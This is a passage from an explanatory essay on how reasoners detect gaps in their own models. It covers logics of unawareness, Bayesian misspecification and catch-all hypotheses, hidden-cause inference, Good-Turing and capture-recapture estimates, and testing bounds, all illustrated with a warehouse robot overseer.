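The agent is unaware of an event if the event includes one state and excludes another that the agent cannot distinguish from it. In each of the four states there is at least one such event, so in state 1 the agent knows that there is something it is unaware of. To know which event it was, the agent would need an event of which it is unaware in all four states. That event would have to separate states 2, 3 and 4 from one another, which is impossible because each state is either inside the event or outside it, so at least two of the three are on the same side. The agent therefore cannot know in state 1 what it is unaware of. All three axioms hold in state 1. KU introspection fails in state 2, where the agent knows that it is unaware of the event {3}, but state 2 does not have to be real.

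Fritz and Lederman's defence requires at least one of two principles about awareness to be false. They prove that ordinary state spaces do rule out unawareness at every real state if an agent that is aware of "p and q" must be aware of p and of q, and an agent that is aware of "not p" must be aware of p. They reject the principle about "and", at least when awareness means having the concepts needed to conceive of an event. "There is a black hole and there is no black hole" describes the same impossible event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", so someone can conceive of that event through sheep without having the concept of a black hole.

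How convincing this is depends on the kind of world model. The principle looks right for a hand-written list of facts, because a program that stores the formula "p and q" has also stored q. A logic of sentences fits that kind of model better. Fritz and Lederman's groups of indistinguishable states are closer to a neural network that compresses different scenes into the same internal code.

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, blocks the proof at step 2 by weakening plausibility. In this version, an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E, except where "the agent does not know E" is true in every state. Step 2 falls under this exception because it applies plausibility to U(E), an event that the agent never knows.

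Holliday's justification is that different sentences can describe the same event. "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is true in every state, so it describes the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining". Watson knows that event, but he need not understand every sentence that describes it. Holliday constructs models in which agents are unaware of things even though the weakened axiom, the two introspection axioms and necessitation all hold. States in these models can be partial, so one state can settle what Ann does in a game but leave open what Bob does.

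Holliday also objects to defining unawareness as double ignorance, which means not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it. Li uses this definition, as do Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. Suppose an investor is sure that he knows a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and hiding it through a sophisticated fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he is sure that he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, although he has been thinking about it all along. He is actually unaware of that kind of fraud. Similarly, if an overseer wrongly but confidently judges an aisle to be safe, its double ignorance does not establish that it lacks a concept, since it may have misread a sensor.

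### Grounds for thinking that something is missing

Schipper wanted to make awareness of unawareness usable in economic models without requiring economists to learn a logic with quantifiers over formulas. He adds to each state in the lattice a "domain of discourse", a set of events that people can refer to, which may include events that a given agent cannot understand. In his example, a German hears an Inuit make a statement containing the word *muruaneq*, which means a kind of soft deep snow. The German cannot tell when the statement would be true, but realises that it must be about something.

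With this addition, an agent can be unsure whether it is missing anything. In Schipper's simplest example, the agent considers two states possible. They differ only in their domains of discourse, and only one contains an event beyond the agent's understanding. KU and AU introspection still hold for each particular event, in the form that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper gave them. However, Schipper reads his quantifier as "there might exist", so an agent in these models may know only that something might be missing.

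Schipper also gives an example about choosing whom to consult. Person 1 knows that person 3 is aware of everything person 2 is aware of, and more. Person 1 also knows that person 2 knows whether some event has occurred, while person 3 is aware of the event but does not know whether it has occurred. Person 1 may therefore want to consult both, even though person 1 is unaware of every event on which they differ. An overseer would face a similar choice between a broad hazard database and a single specialised sensor.

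In all these models, the analyst decides in advance which states the agent considers possible, and therefore whether the agent knows it has gaps. A real overseer would need evidence that it has them. According to Schipper, Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people should infer by induction, from past experience and from the unawareness of others, that they may be unaware of something too.

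Suppose the warehouse staff have had to add a new kind of hazard to the overseer's model in nine of the past ten months. In the eleventh month, the overseer would have good reason to doubt that its list was complete, even though it could not describe the next addition. It would have similar reason for doubt if the overseers of a dozen similar warehouses had each turned out to lack some category.

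This is a good reason for general caution, but it applies equally to every aisle, so the overseer cannot use it to decide which route to refuse. The record of past surprises is also biased, because it includes only the gaps that somebody noticed. A missing variable whose effects were already present when engineers calibrated the model may never have surprised anyone. A year without surprises is therefore weaker evidence of a complete model than it appears. It also remains unclear from this argument how much probability the overseer should give to the catch-all hypothesis, that every explanation listed so far is false.

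The logics of unawareness can express consistently that something is missing, but they give no procedure for finding out whether it is. Ågotnes and Alechina's decidability result means that a program can check whether "the overseer is unaware of something" follows from given premises. The overseer that cannot tell whether its state's language includes z has no premise that settles the question, and it cannot deduce one. It needs new information, such as a robot's delay that no listed cause explains, or an inspector's mention of a hazard it has no entry for.

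## Probability when the true hypothesis is not on the list

An unexplained delay helps the overseer only if the overseer recognises that none of its listed causes explains it. The work on machine faults showed that ordinary Bayesian updating can instead settle on a wrong cause from the list.

Bayesian updating starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. It multiplies each prior by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. It then divides the results by their total, so the new probabilities (the posterior) add up to one whatever the data are. The posterior can therefore show which listed hypothesis did best, but not whether all of them fit the data badly. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true.

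### A coin that alternates

Suppose a list contains two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands heads with probability 0.5 and the other that it lands heads with probability 0.7. The hypotheses have equal priors, and under both, the flips are independent. Someone flips the coin twenty times, and the results alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads.

The sequence has ten heads and ten tails. A 0.5 coin produces this exact sequence with probability 0.5²⁰, or about 9.5 in ten million. A 0.7 coin produces it with probability 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3¹⁰, or about 1.7 in ten million. The posterior probability of the 0.5 hypothesis is therefore 9.5/(9.5 + 1.7), or about 0.85.

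Yet the coin switched faces at all nineteen opportunities. A fair coin with independent flips does that with probability 2⁻¹⁹, or 1 in 524,288. More alternating flips raise the posterior probability of the 0.5 hypothesis. After 100 flips it is above 0.999, even though the evidence against independent flips is by then overwhelming.

A fair coin gives every sequence of twenty flips the same tiny probability, so the tiny likelihood alone is not a warning. The number of switches between heads and tails should arouse suspicion, but updating doesn't use it, because the two likelihoods depend only on the number of heads. Reordering the flips would leave the posterior at 0.85.

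### Where the posterior ends up

The coin is an instance of a general result, which Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, trace to work by Berk in 1966. For each hypothesis θ, let d(θ) be the average amount per observation by which the log-probability of the data under the true process exceeds their log-probability under θ. A perfect hypothesis has a d of zero, and worse ones have higher values. Let d* be the lowest value on the list. After n observations, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior is roughly proportional to:

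p(θ) · exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

For the alternating coin, d is about 0.693 for the 0.5 hypothesis and 0.780 for the 0.7 hypothesis. The difference is 0.087, so each flip multiplies the odds on 0.7 by e^(−0.087), or about 0.92. Twenty flips reduce those odds from 1 to about 0.17, which again gives the 0.5 hypothesis a posterior of 0.85.

The formula contains only differences between hypotheses, so d*, the distance from the best listed hypothesis to the truth, cancels out. A list whose best member is almost right can therefore produce the same posterior as a list whose best member is badly wrong.

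Gelman and Shalizi warn that the winning hypothesis may give wrong values for the quantities that matter, and may not even predict best. If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior can swing between them forever. Suppose the coin is fair but the list contains only 0.3 and 0.7. Getting 55 heads in 100 flips is ordinary for a fair coin, but it gives odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of 0.7. A later excess of tails can produce equally strong odds in favour of 0.3.

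An agent that relies on updating alone has no reason to expect any of this. By a classical theorem, its posterior will converge on the truth if the truth is on its list and the data are informative enough. The agent gives probability zero to the truth being off the list, so it treats convergence as certain.

### Checking the model against simulated data

Gelman and Shalizi argue that statisticians should step outside the posterior and test the model as a whole. The method they recommend is the posterior predictive check. For the coin it works like this:

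1. Compute the posterior, which is 0.85 for the 0.5 hypothesis and 0.15 for the 0.7 hypothesis.
2. Pick one of the hypotheses at random with those probabilities, and simulate twenty flips from it. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose a test statistic, which is a number that summarises a set of flips, and compute it for the real flips and for every simulated set.
4. Find the share of simulated sets whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. A very small share means that the real data would be surprising if the model were right.

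If the statistic is the number of heads, the check shows no problem, since about half of the simulated sets have ten heads or fewer. If the statistic is the number of switches, only about one simulated set in 600,000 has nineteen, which is reason to reject the whole list even without a third hypothesis.

A check can detect only departures that affect the statistic it computes. Suppose the coin instead repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails. Twenty flips then contain ten heads and nine switches, and a fair coin produces 9.5 switches on average. The flips pass both checks, although they are as regular as before. Comparing each flip with the one two places earlier would expose the pattern, because the two differ in all eighteen comparisons.

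In a warehouse with twenty aisles, a check on the average travel time could easily miss an oil spill. If the spill adds two seconds to each trip through aisle 7, and the robots use all the aisles equally, the average rises by only a tenth of a second. Checking each aisle separately would reveal the delay, but somebody has to think of dividing the data by aisle, and dividing it by time of day or by robot would be just as reasonable beforehand. Passing a check is therefore good evidence only about errors that the check would probably have caught. Gelman and Shalizi take this point from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls such a check severe.

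A well-chosen check can also show how to repair the model. Gelman and his colleagues modelled how income affects voting in American states. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers against the model's curves showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They never computed the probability that either model was true. When they added ethnic groups after the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again.

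With enough data, almost any model fails some check. An overseer with millions of position reports could reject its rule of motion over a discrepancy of a millimetre. Gelman and Shalizi therefore advise designing checks to detect errors that would invalidate a particular conclusion. In the warehouse, these are errors large enough to cause a collision.

### Two recent approaches

Someone has to choose the statistic for a posterior predictive check. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, propose a test that compares two ways of fitting the same model. Let Q be a distribution of probability over the model's parameter values θ, and let Q₀ be the prior. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises:

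−Σᵢ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, Q₀)

The last term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The alternative, which they call the predictively oriented posterior, swaps the logarithm and the average:

−Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, Q₀)

The ordinary version gives more weight to parameter values that each predict the data well, while the alternative favors a mixture of values whose pooled prediction is good. As data accumulate, the two should converge on the same predictions if the model is right. When the model is wrong, a mixture may fit better than any single value, in which case their predictions continue to differ.

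The fair coin with only 0.3 and 0.7 on the list is a case where this works. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the ordinary posterior is almost entirely on 0.7 and gives heads a probability of about 70%. The best mixture puts some weight on each hypothesis and gives heads about 55%. The difference shows that something is wrong with the list.

The same test cannot catch the alternating coin. Both formulas score each flip separately and add up the scores, so the order of the flips doesn't affect either, and the result is the same as for any other run with ten heads. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the observations are independent given the inputs, which a posterior predictive check does not require. The analyst doesn't have to choose a statistic for the new test, but the test cannot detect some departures from the model.

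To decide how large a difference is suspicious, Liu and colleagues simulate many datasets from the fitted model and measure the difference in each. Their theorem on the false alarm rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it needs further conditions that they have not shown to hold in general. Their main application was seismic tomography, which reconstructs the speed of waves underground from their arrival times at sensors. The simulations would have taken too long there, so Liu and colleagues compared the two results by eye. They could distinguish a correct model from one with the sensors in the wrong places.

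Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, define novelty relative to a set of hypotheses. An observer keeps collecting data until it can either accept a hypothesis or reject all of them. Until then, the matter is undetermined. They call both outcomes identification, although rejecting every hypothesis shows only that the set is misspecified.

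Their rule for random processes uses the "typical set" from information theory. If a process has an entropy of H bits per observation, a sequence x of length L is typical when:

2^(−L(H+ε)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−L(H−ε))

The sequence must be about as probable as the process's sequences usually are, within a tolerance ε. For the 0.7 coin, H is about 0.88, so a typical run of twenty flips has a probability near 2^(−17.6). The alternating run has a probability of 2^(−22.5), about thirty times lower, so a strict tolerance would rule out the 0.7 hypothesis. But a fair coin gives every run a probability of exactly 2⁻²⁰, so every run is typical of it, including the alternating one. Prijatelj and colleagues allow a separate measure of dissimilarity between the data and each hypothesis, which again somebody must choose. This measure could detect the alternation if it took order into account.

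### A hypothesis that means "none of these"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a different remedy, which is to add a catch-all hypothesis that every explicit hypothesis is false. The probabilities still add up to one, but some of that total now belongs to possibilities that nobody has described.

Updating the probability of the catch-all requires a likelihood, but "none of these" does not specify one. Suppose the alternating coin's list gets a catch-all with a prior of 1%, and the two explicit hypotheses share the rest. Spreading the catch-all's probability evenly over all sequences of twenty flips gives it a posterior of 1.7%. Reserving one part in a thousand of that probability for strict alternation gives it a posterior of 90%. The data are the same in both cases, and the definition of the catch-all does not favour either choice.

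Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question of the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable" and wrote that answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. Gelman and Shalizi argue that adding a catch-all would substantially change the other probabilities even if its likelihood were known, so they don't consider it a minor technical repair.

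*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) points out that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory, so listing every possibility in advance cannot solve the problem either. Some researchers have instead changed the foundations of Bayesian reasoning, for example with infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

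### Adding hypotheses along the way

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all but assign it no numerical probabilities. In their example of "open-minded Bayesianism", a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five are positive. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it does not. The probability of five positives is then 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen follows the rules and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ if it does not, so with equal priors she should consider it about three million times more probable that the kitchen breaks the rules.

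But five infected dishes would be unlikely even in a careless kitchen, and she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would be certain to produce five positives. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

Standard updating has no step for adding that third hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn write the catch-all's prior as an unknown τ and its likelihood for the evidence E as an unknown x(E). The total probability of the evidence is then:

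P(E) = Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) · P(E | Hⱼ) + τ · x(E)

The inspector cannot compute the probability of any hypothesis because the total contains two unknowns. But the total is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when she divides one posterior by another, and the ratio is still three million. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, contaminated strips, she takes its prior out of τ. This makes the catch-all smaller but does not change the ratios among the old hypotheses.

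Wenmackers and Romeijn call this version "vocal" because the unknowns appear in every calculation. A "silent" version drops them and makes every probability conditional on the true hypothesis being on the current list. They recommend a hybrid that uses the silent version most of the time and brings the catch-all back in when a new hypothesis is proposed.

Under this approach, the inspector learns only what to believe on the assumption that her list is complete. An overseer built this way could report that a worn wheel is ten times more probable than a low battery, but not that a worn wheel is probable. An overseer that must decide whether to stop a robot often needs the second kind of statement. Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their system. They suggest that a low likelihood under every listed hypothesis may prompt it, provided that some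 other result would have been much more probable. The inspector's case meets that condition, because a careful kitchen would produce five negative tests 95% of the time. The alternating coin meets it too, because a 0.7 coin would produce twenty heads about 8 times in 10,000, which is hundreds of times more often than either hypothesis produces the alternating run. But any ordinary-looking run with ten heads also meets it, so the condition does not single out the alternating run.

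### When new hypotheses crowd out the true one

An overseer that can add hypotheses can also add bad ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that once the true hypothesis is on an open-minded agent's list, the agent still converges on the truth if only finitely many hypotheses are added later, because after the last addition it is an ordinary Bayesian. They proved that convergence can fail if there is no limit on later additions.

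Their example of the silent version is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The true hypothesis is on the list, but new hypotheses keep arriving, each predicting with certainty that the next flip will be tails. The rules allow the agent to give each new hypothesis a posterior of, say, 15%. The agent then repeatedly assigns tails a probability of at least 15%, however long it watches, although the correct probability is 10%.

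The hybrid version limits how much of the catch-all's prior new hypotheses can receive, but the limit does not prevent errors from hypotheses made to fit past data. Suppose a coin is fair and the hypothesis that it is fair has almost all of the prior. After twenty flips, that hypothesis has a likelihood of about one in a million. Somebody now proposes that the coin was bound to produce the twenty results observed, which gives the new hypothesis a likelihood of 1. Even with a prior of one in 100,000, it comes out about ten times more probable than the true hypothesis. If people keep proposing such hypotheses at long enough intervals, each with its own wrong prediction for the next flip, the agent's predictions never settle on 50%.

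Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair prevents a new hypothesis from gaining an advantage by fitting data already seen. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted those data exactly as well as the agent itself did. The hypothesis's posterior therefore equals its prior when it is added, and only its later predictions can raise it. If new hypotheses also share a fixed total of prior probability, the agent's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the whole future, but they could not prove it.

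The repair would slow the food inspector down, because the five positive tests that made her suspicious would no longer count as evidence that the strips are contaminated. Each further positive test favours contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by a factor of five. If she gives contaminated strips a prior of 10% and a careless kitchen nearly all of the rest, three more positive tests would raise the probability of contaminated strips to about 93%. For an overseer, this delay seems reasonable when new observations are easy to get, as when a robot reports every second, but it is a bad trade when the next observation might be a collision.

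### How likely is it that the list is incomplete?

None of these systems determines how large the catch-all's probability should be. The philosopher Kyle Stanford approached the question through history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He described scientists who ruled out every rival they could think of and became confident in the theory that remained. Other scientists later proposed serious alternatives that the earlier ones had missed. He concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived alternatives too, and that scientists should use these theories without believing them.

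*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best existing one, the catch-all hypothesis, that the true theory is not on the list, should be about as probable as that best theory. Suppose each has a probability of 0.3 and the other listed theories share the remaining 0.4. Refuting all of those rivals would raise the best theory's probability only to 0.5. Raising it further would require evidence against the catch-all, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against a theory that nobody has formulated.

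The same paper disputes that history supports this conclusion. Stanford's cases show at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that any exist now. It is also unclear where the argument applies, because people who misjudge whether a list is complete will also misjudge which lists to worry about. Part of this criticism applies to the warehouse record of nine new hazards in ten months, since the ninth addition might have completed the list. But the record is stronger evidence than Stanford's cases because it concerns the same building and the same list, and the additions had not stopped.

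Rowbottom thinks the challenge holds even without any prediction from history. A theory's advantage over its known rivals is relative, so giving the theory a high absolute probability also requires some reason to think that no serious rival is missing. On this view, someone who trusts the list has to supply that reason. That seems the right standard for an overseer about to approve a dangerous action.

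An unsuccessful search for alternatives might be such a reason. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, given five assumptions, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that a theory fits all past and future observations. The two assumptions they consider most important are that the failed search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that the difficulty of the search is independent of that number. They also assume that having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right, and never makes an alternative harder to find. The proof allows the number of alternatives to be infinite, as long as this is not certain.

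A failed search may also mean that the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alternatives exist and an independent 50% chance that the problem is hard. If alternatives exist, the search misses them 10% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one. After a failed search, the probability that no alternatives exist rises to 67%, but the probability that the problem is hard also rises, to 63%. If the overseer already knew that the problem was hard, the failure would raise the probability that no alternatives exist from 50% to only 53%. Dawid and colleagues accept that this limits the argument, and that scientists may weigh it differently.

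### Neptune and Vulcan

Even a clear misfit is not enough to tell us what is missing. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's law of gravity, even after they allowed for the pull of the other known planets. Some wondered whether the law failed so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky with a telescope in Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

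In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving forward slightly faster than Newton's law allowed. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. He proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen one crossing the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, including during total eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the excess without an extra planet.

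Neptune was an individual missing from astronomers' world model, so they only needed to add it to their list of planets. Mercury's orbit exposed an error in the model's rule of motion, which adding another planet could not fix. Astronomers could detect this misfit decades before they could identify its cause. Gelman and Shalizi count it among the anomalies that had made it clear that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before anyone had a replacement.

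Le Verrier's reasoning about Vulcan was sensible, since the same method had already led to the discovery of Neptune. Each hypothesis implied a rough location for the unseen planet, so astronomers could distinguish the two cases by looking. Failing to find Vulcan was weaker evidence than finding Neptune, because supporters of unseen matter could still suggest bodies too small to see or a cloud of dust.

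An overseer faces the same choice when robot 2 keeps arriving late from aisle 7. It could add an unseen obstacle to its list of objects or lower the speed its rule of motion uses for that aisle, and either change would fit the delays. Even a test run down the other side of the aisle could not distinguish an obstacle from a patch of oil on one side.

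## What statistics can infer about causes and kinds never observed

Robot 2's delays alone could not show whether an unseen obstacle or a wrong speed caused them. Records of several quantities at once can support stronger conclusions, because the pattern of which quantities vary together sometimes implies a cause that nobody recorded. The number of rare events in a log also gives an estimate of how much the log has not yet covered.

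### A hidden common cause

Suppose robots 1 and 2 often make trips at the same time, and the overseer logs four quantities for each pair of trips:

- A is the weight of robot 1's load.
- B is robot 1's delay.
- C is robot 2's delay.
- D is the weight of robot 2's load.

Two quantities are dependent if knowing one helps predict the other. In this log, A and B are dependent because heavier loads slow robot 1, and C and D are dependent because heavier loads slow robot 2. B and C are also dependent because the two robots tend to be late together. The other three pairs (A and C, B and D, A and D) are independent.

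The overseer could not work out from the delays alone why the robots are late together. Robot 1 might be holding up robot 2, robot 2 might be holding up robot 1, or something else might be slowing both. It can use the loads to rule out the first two explanations.

The argument needs two assumptions from causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from statistical patterns. The Markov assumption is that, given its direct causes, a quantity is independent of everything except its own effects. It follows that two quantities are dependent only if one causes the other or something causes both. The faithfulness assumption works in the opposite direction: if one quantity causes another, or something causes both, then the two are dependent, because separate influences never cancel exactly. The reasoning then goes as follows:

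1. Suppose B causes C. Since A and B are dependent, A causes B, B causes A, or something causes both. In every case A has a causal connection to C through B, so A and C should be dependent. They are independent, so B does not cause C.
2. The same argument with D in place of A shows that C does not cause B.
3. B and C are dependent and neither causes the other, so something causes both.
4. That cause is not A, which is independent of C, and it is not D, which is independent of B. It must be something the overseer does not log.

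In this warehouse the hidden cause is the radio interference, which slows both robots at once. If each robot's delay is the sum of its own load effect and a shared interference effect, and the three effects are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 between each load and its robot's delay, 0.5 between the two delays, and zero for the other pairs.

The overseer has now detected a missing variable and learned that it affects both delays but neither load. It still can't distinguish interference from, say, a weak battery charger that both robots share. There could also be several hidden causes.

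In the 1990s Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, a general procedure for this kind of reasoning. It tests many pairs of variables for independence, often while holding other variables fixed, and marks the links that must come from a hidden common cause.

### When the pattern does not appear

Many hidden causes leave no such pattern. If only robot 2 uses aisle 7, the oil there affects only C in the log, so it looks like random variation in robot 2's delays. Interference of constant strength would slow both robots by the same amount on every trip, so it would not make their delays vary together. A hidden cause that affected all four quantities would make every pair dependent, and the overseer would have no independent pair to reason from.

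The loads also have to be independent of each other. If the dispatcher gives both robots heavier loads on busy days, the pairs A and D, A and C, and B and D all become dependent. The overseer might recover the pattern by comparing only trips with equal loads, but it would need many more trips.

Faithfulness can fail too. Suppose robot 1's delays hold up robot 2, but the dispatcher gives robot 2 a shorter route whenever robot 1 has a heavy load. If the two effects cancel exactly, A and C are independent, and the overseer infers a hidden cause that does not exist. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with little data the overseer can't tell it from approximate cancellation. In 100 pairs of trips, two independent quantities can show a correlation of 0.2 by chance, so the overseer can't rule out a real link of that size.

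### Estimating how much is still unseen

A log of incidents supports a different inference, about kinds of incident that have not happened yet. Suppose the warehouse log holds 1,000 incidents, and 40 of them are of a type that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is:

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of incidents) = 40/1,000 = 4%

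I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The estimate works because an incident removed at random from the log can stand in for the next incident after the other 999, provided all incidents are independent draws from one unchanging source. The removed incident's type is absent from the other 999 only if it appeared once in the full log, which happens 4% of the time. The estimate is therefore right on average for a log of 999, and very slightly too high for a log of 1,000.

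The same idea applies to anything that can be sorted into types. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces it through Ronald Fisher's work on unseen animal species to a 1976 analysis by Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted, who treated the words in Shakespeare's writings as species. They concluded that the data were consistent with Shakespeare knowing at least 35,000 words that he never used in those writings.

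A 4% estimate does not reveal how many unseen types there are, let alone what they are. It would fit 400 unseen types with a probability of 0.01% each, or 4,000 with 0.001% each.

The estimate can also be some way off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. With N incidents, the estimate is within the following distance of the true probability, with confidence 1 − γ:

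1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N)

With 1,000 incidents and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. With 100,000 incidents, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the typical error is smaller.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Software developers face this problem before every release. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the Good–Turing estimate to reports from test users. They argue that the probability of meeting an undiscovered defect matters more than the number of defects remaining, because ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

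The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, against a true average of 27.7%. But it fell below the true value in 47% of individual runs, so a developer who relied on it as a bound would have understated the risk in those runs. The estimate also applies only to the software in its current state, because fixing a crash on the first screen, for example, lets users reach parts of the program that no tester has used.

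A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low is more likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the probability of a new kind of failure is below some threshold u. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each test multiplies it by:

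1 + λ(u − Z)

Here λ is the size of the bet, and Z is 1 if the test produces a new kind of failure and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is u or higher, the bets do not make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the probability is below u. With u at 10% and λ at 1, each test without a new failure increases the gambler's money by 10%, and each new failure reduces it by 90%, so 32 tests in a row without a new failure are enough to reach 20 units.

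Early tests usually turn up many new failures, which would ruin a gambler who started betting immediately. Li and colleagues therefore average over many gamblers who start at different times and bet different amounts. The method also relies on the fact that the probability of a new kind of failure can only fall as the list of known ones grows.

A test of this method used 4,961 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. The true probability of a new type started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A version that relied partly on cheap, imperfect failure labels cut the number of verified labels to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions.

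This is a modest assurance for 3,045 sessions of testing, since up to one session in ten could still bring a new kind of failure. The bound also doesn't account for severity. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in a million sessions has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in those 3,045. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the harm from events that are rare enough and bad enough.

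The test sessions must also resemble real use. If testers choose different tasks from those users will bring, the developer can correct for this only by knowing how much more or less likely each task is in testing than in real use. Sampling assumptions can also fail in fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. A common type, greybox fuzzing, builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, so its inputs are not independent draws from a fixed source. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work by Liyanage and colleagues showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk that remains after such fuzzing. Developers still often use statistical estimates to help decide when to stop because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*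 (2025) notes, nobody can work out in advance how much of a real program is reachable.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what it displayed in a test, based on how often each item appeared in its answers. Including this unseen knowledge changed the ranking of several common models.

### What counts as a new type

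All these estimates depend on how someone has divided the world into types. If the warehouse log has a single type for spills, a spill in aisle 7 is not a new type after one in aisle 3. With a separate type for spills in each aisle, many more types will appear only once, and the estimated probability of a new type will rise. Both estimates can be correct, because each uses a different definition of a new type.

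*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much estimates of poor coverage can depend on how finely situations are divided. The paper studies devices that recognise a wearer's activity from motion sensors, and estimates how much of real use falls in situations with fewer than five training examples. One of its datasets has 1,533 short recordings of 14 activities. Splitting the activities by sensor tilt gave 44 situations, and splitting them again by intensity of movement gave 78. Each split increased the share of the data in thinly covered situations. Under a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

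Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated these results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any situation that never appeared. The 95% figure therefore covers only rare situations that appeared in the data.

A more basic limit for an overseer is that the Good–Turing estimate covers only incidents that the log would record if they happened. A battery that slowly overheats without affecting any sensor produces no entry, so it contributes nothing to the estimate, however common such overheating is.

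### Estimating what two monitors both missed

A second monitor allows an estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one monitor finds 60 faults in the warehouse and another finds 50, with 30 faults on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's faults. If the two work independently, the second monitor should have found about half of all the faults, so there are about 100. The formula, as *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives it, is:

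N = (N_A × N_B) / N_AB = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different faults, so about 20 faults are on neither list. This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in the next catch had marks. The French study lists four conditions for using it. The sources must be independent, someone must be able to match entries across them, every case must be equally likely to appear in a given source, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count.

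Shared blind spots violate these conditions and make the estimate too low. Suppose the warehouse actually has 200 faults, 100 of which neither monitor's sensors can detect. The monitors still find 60 and 50 of the other 100, with 30 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 100. This implies that they missed 20 faults, when they actually missed 120.

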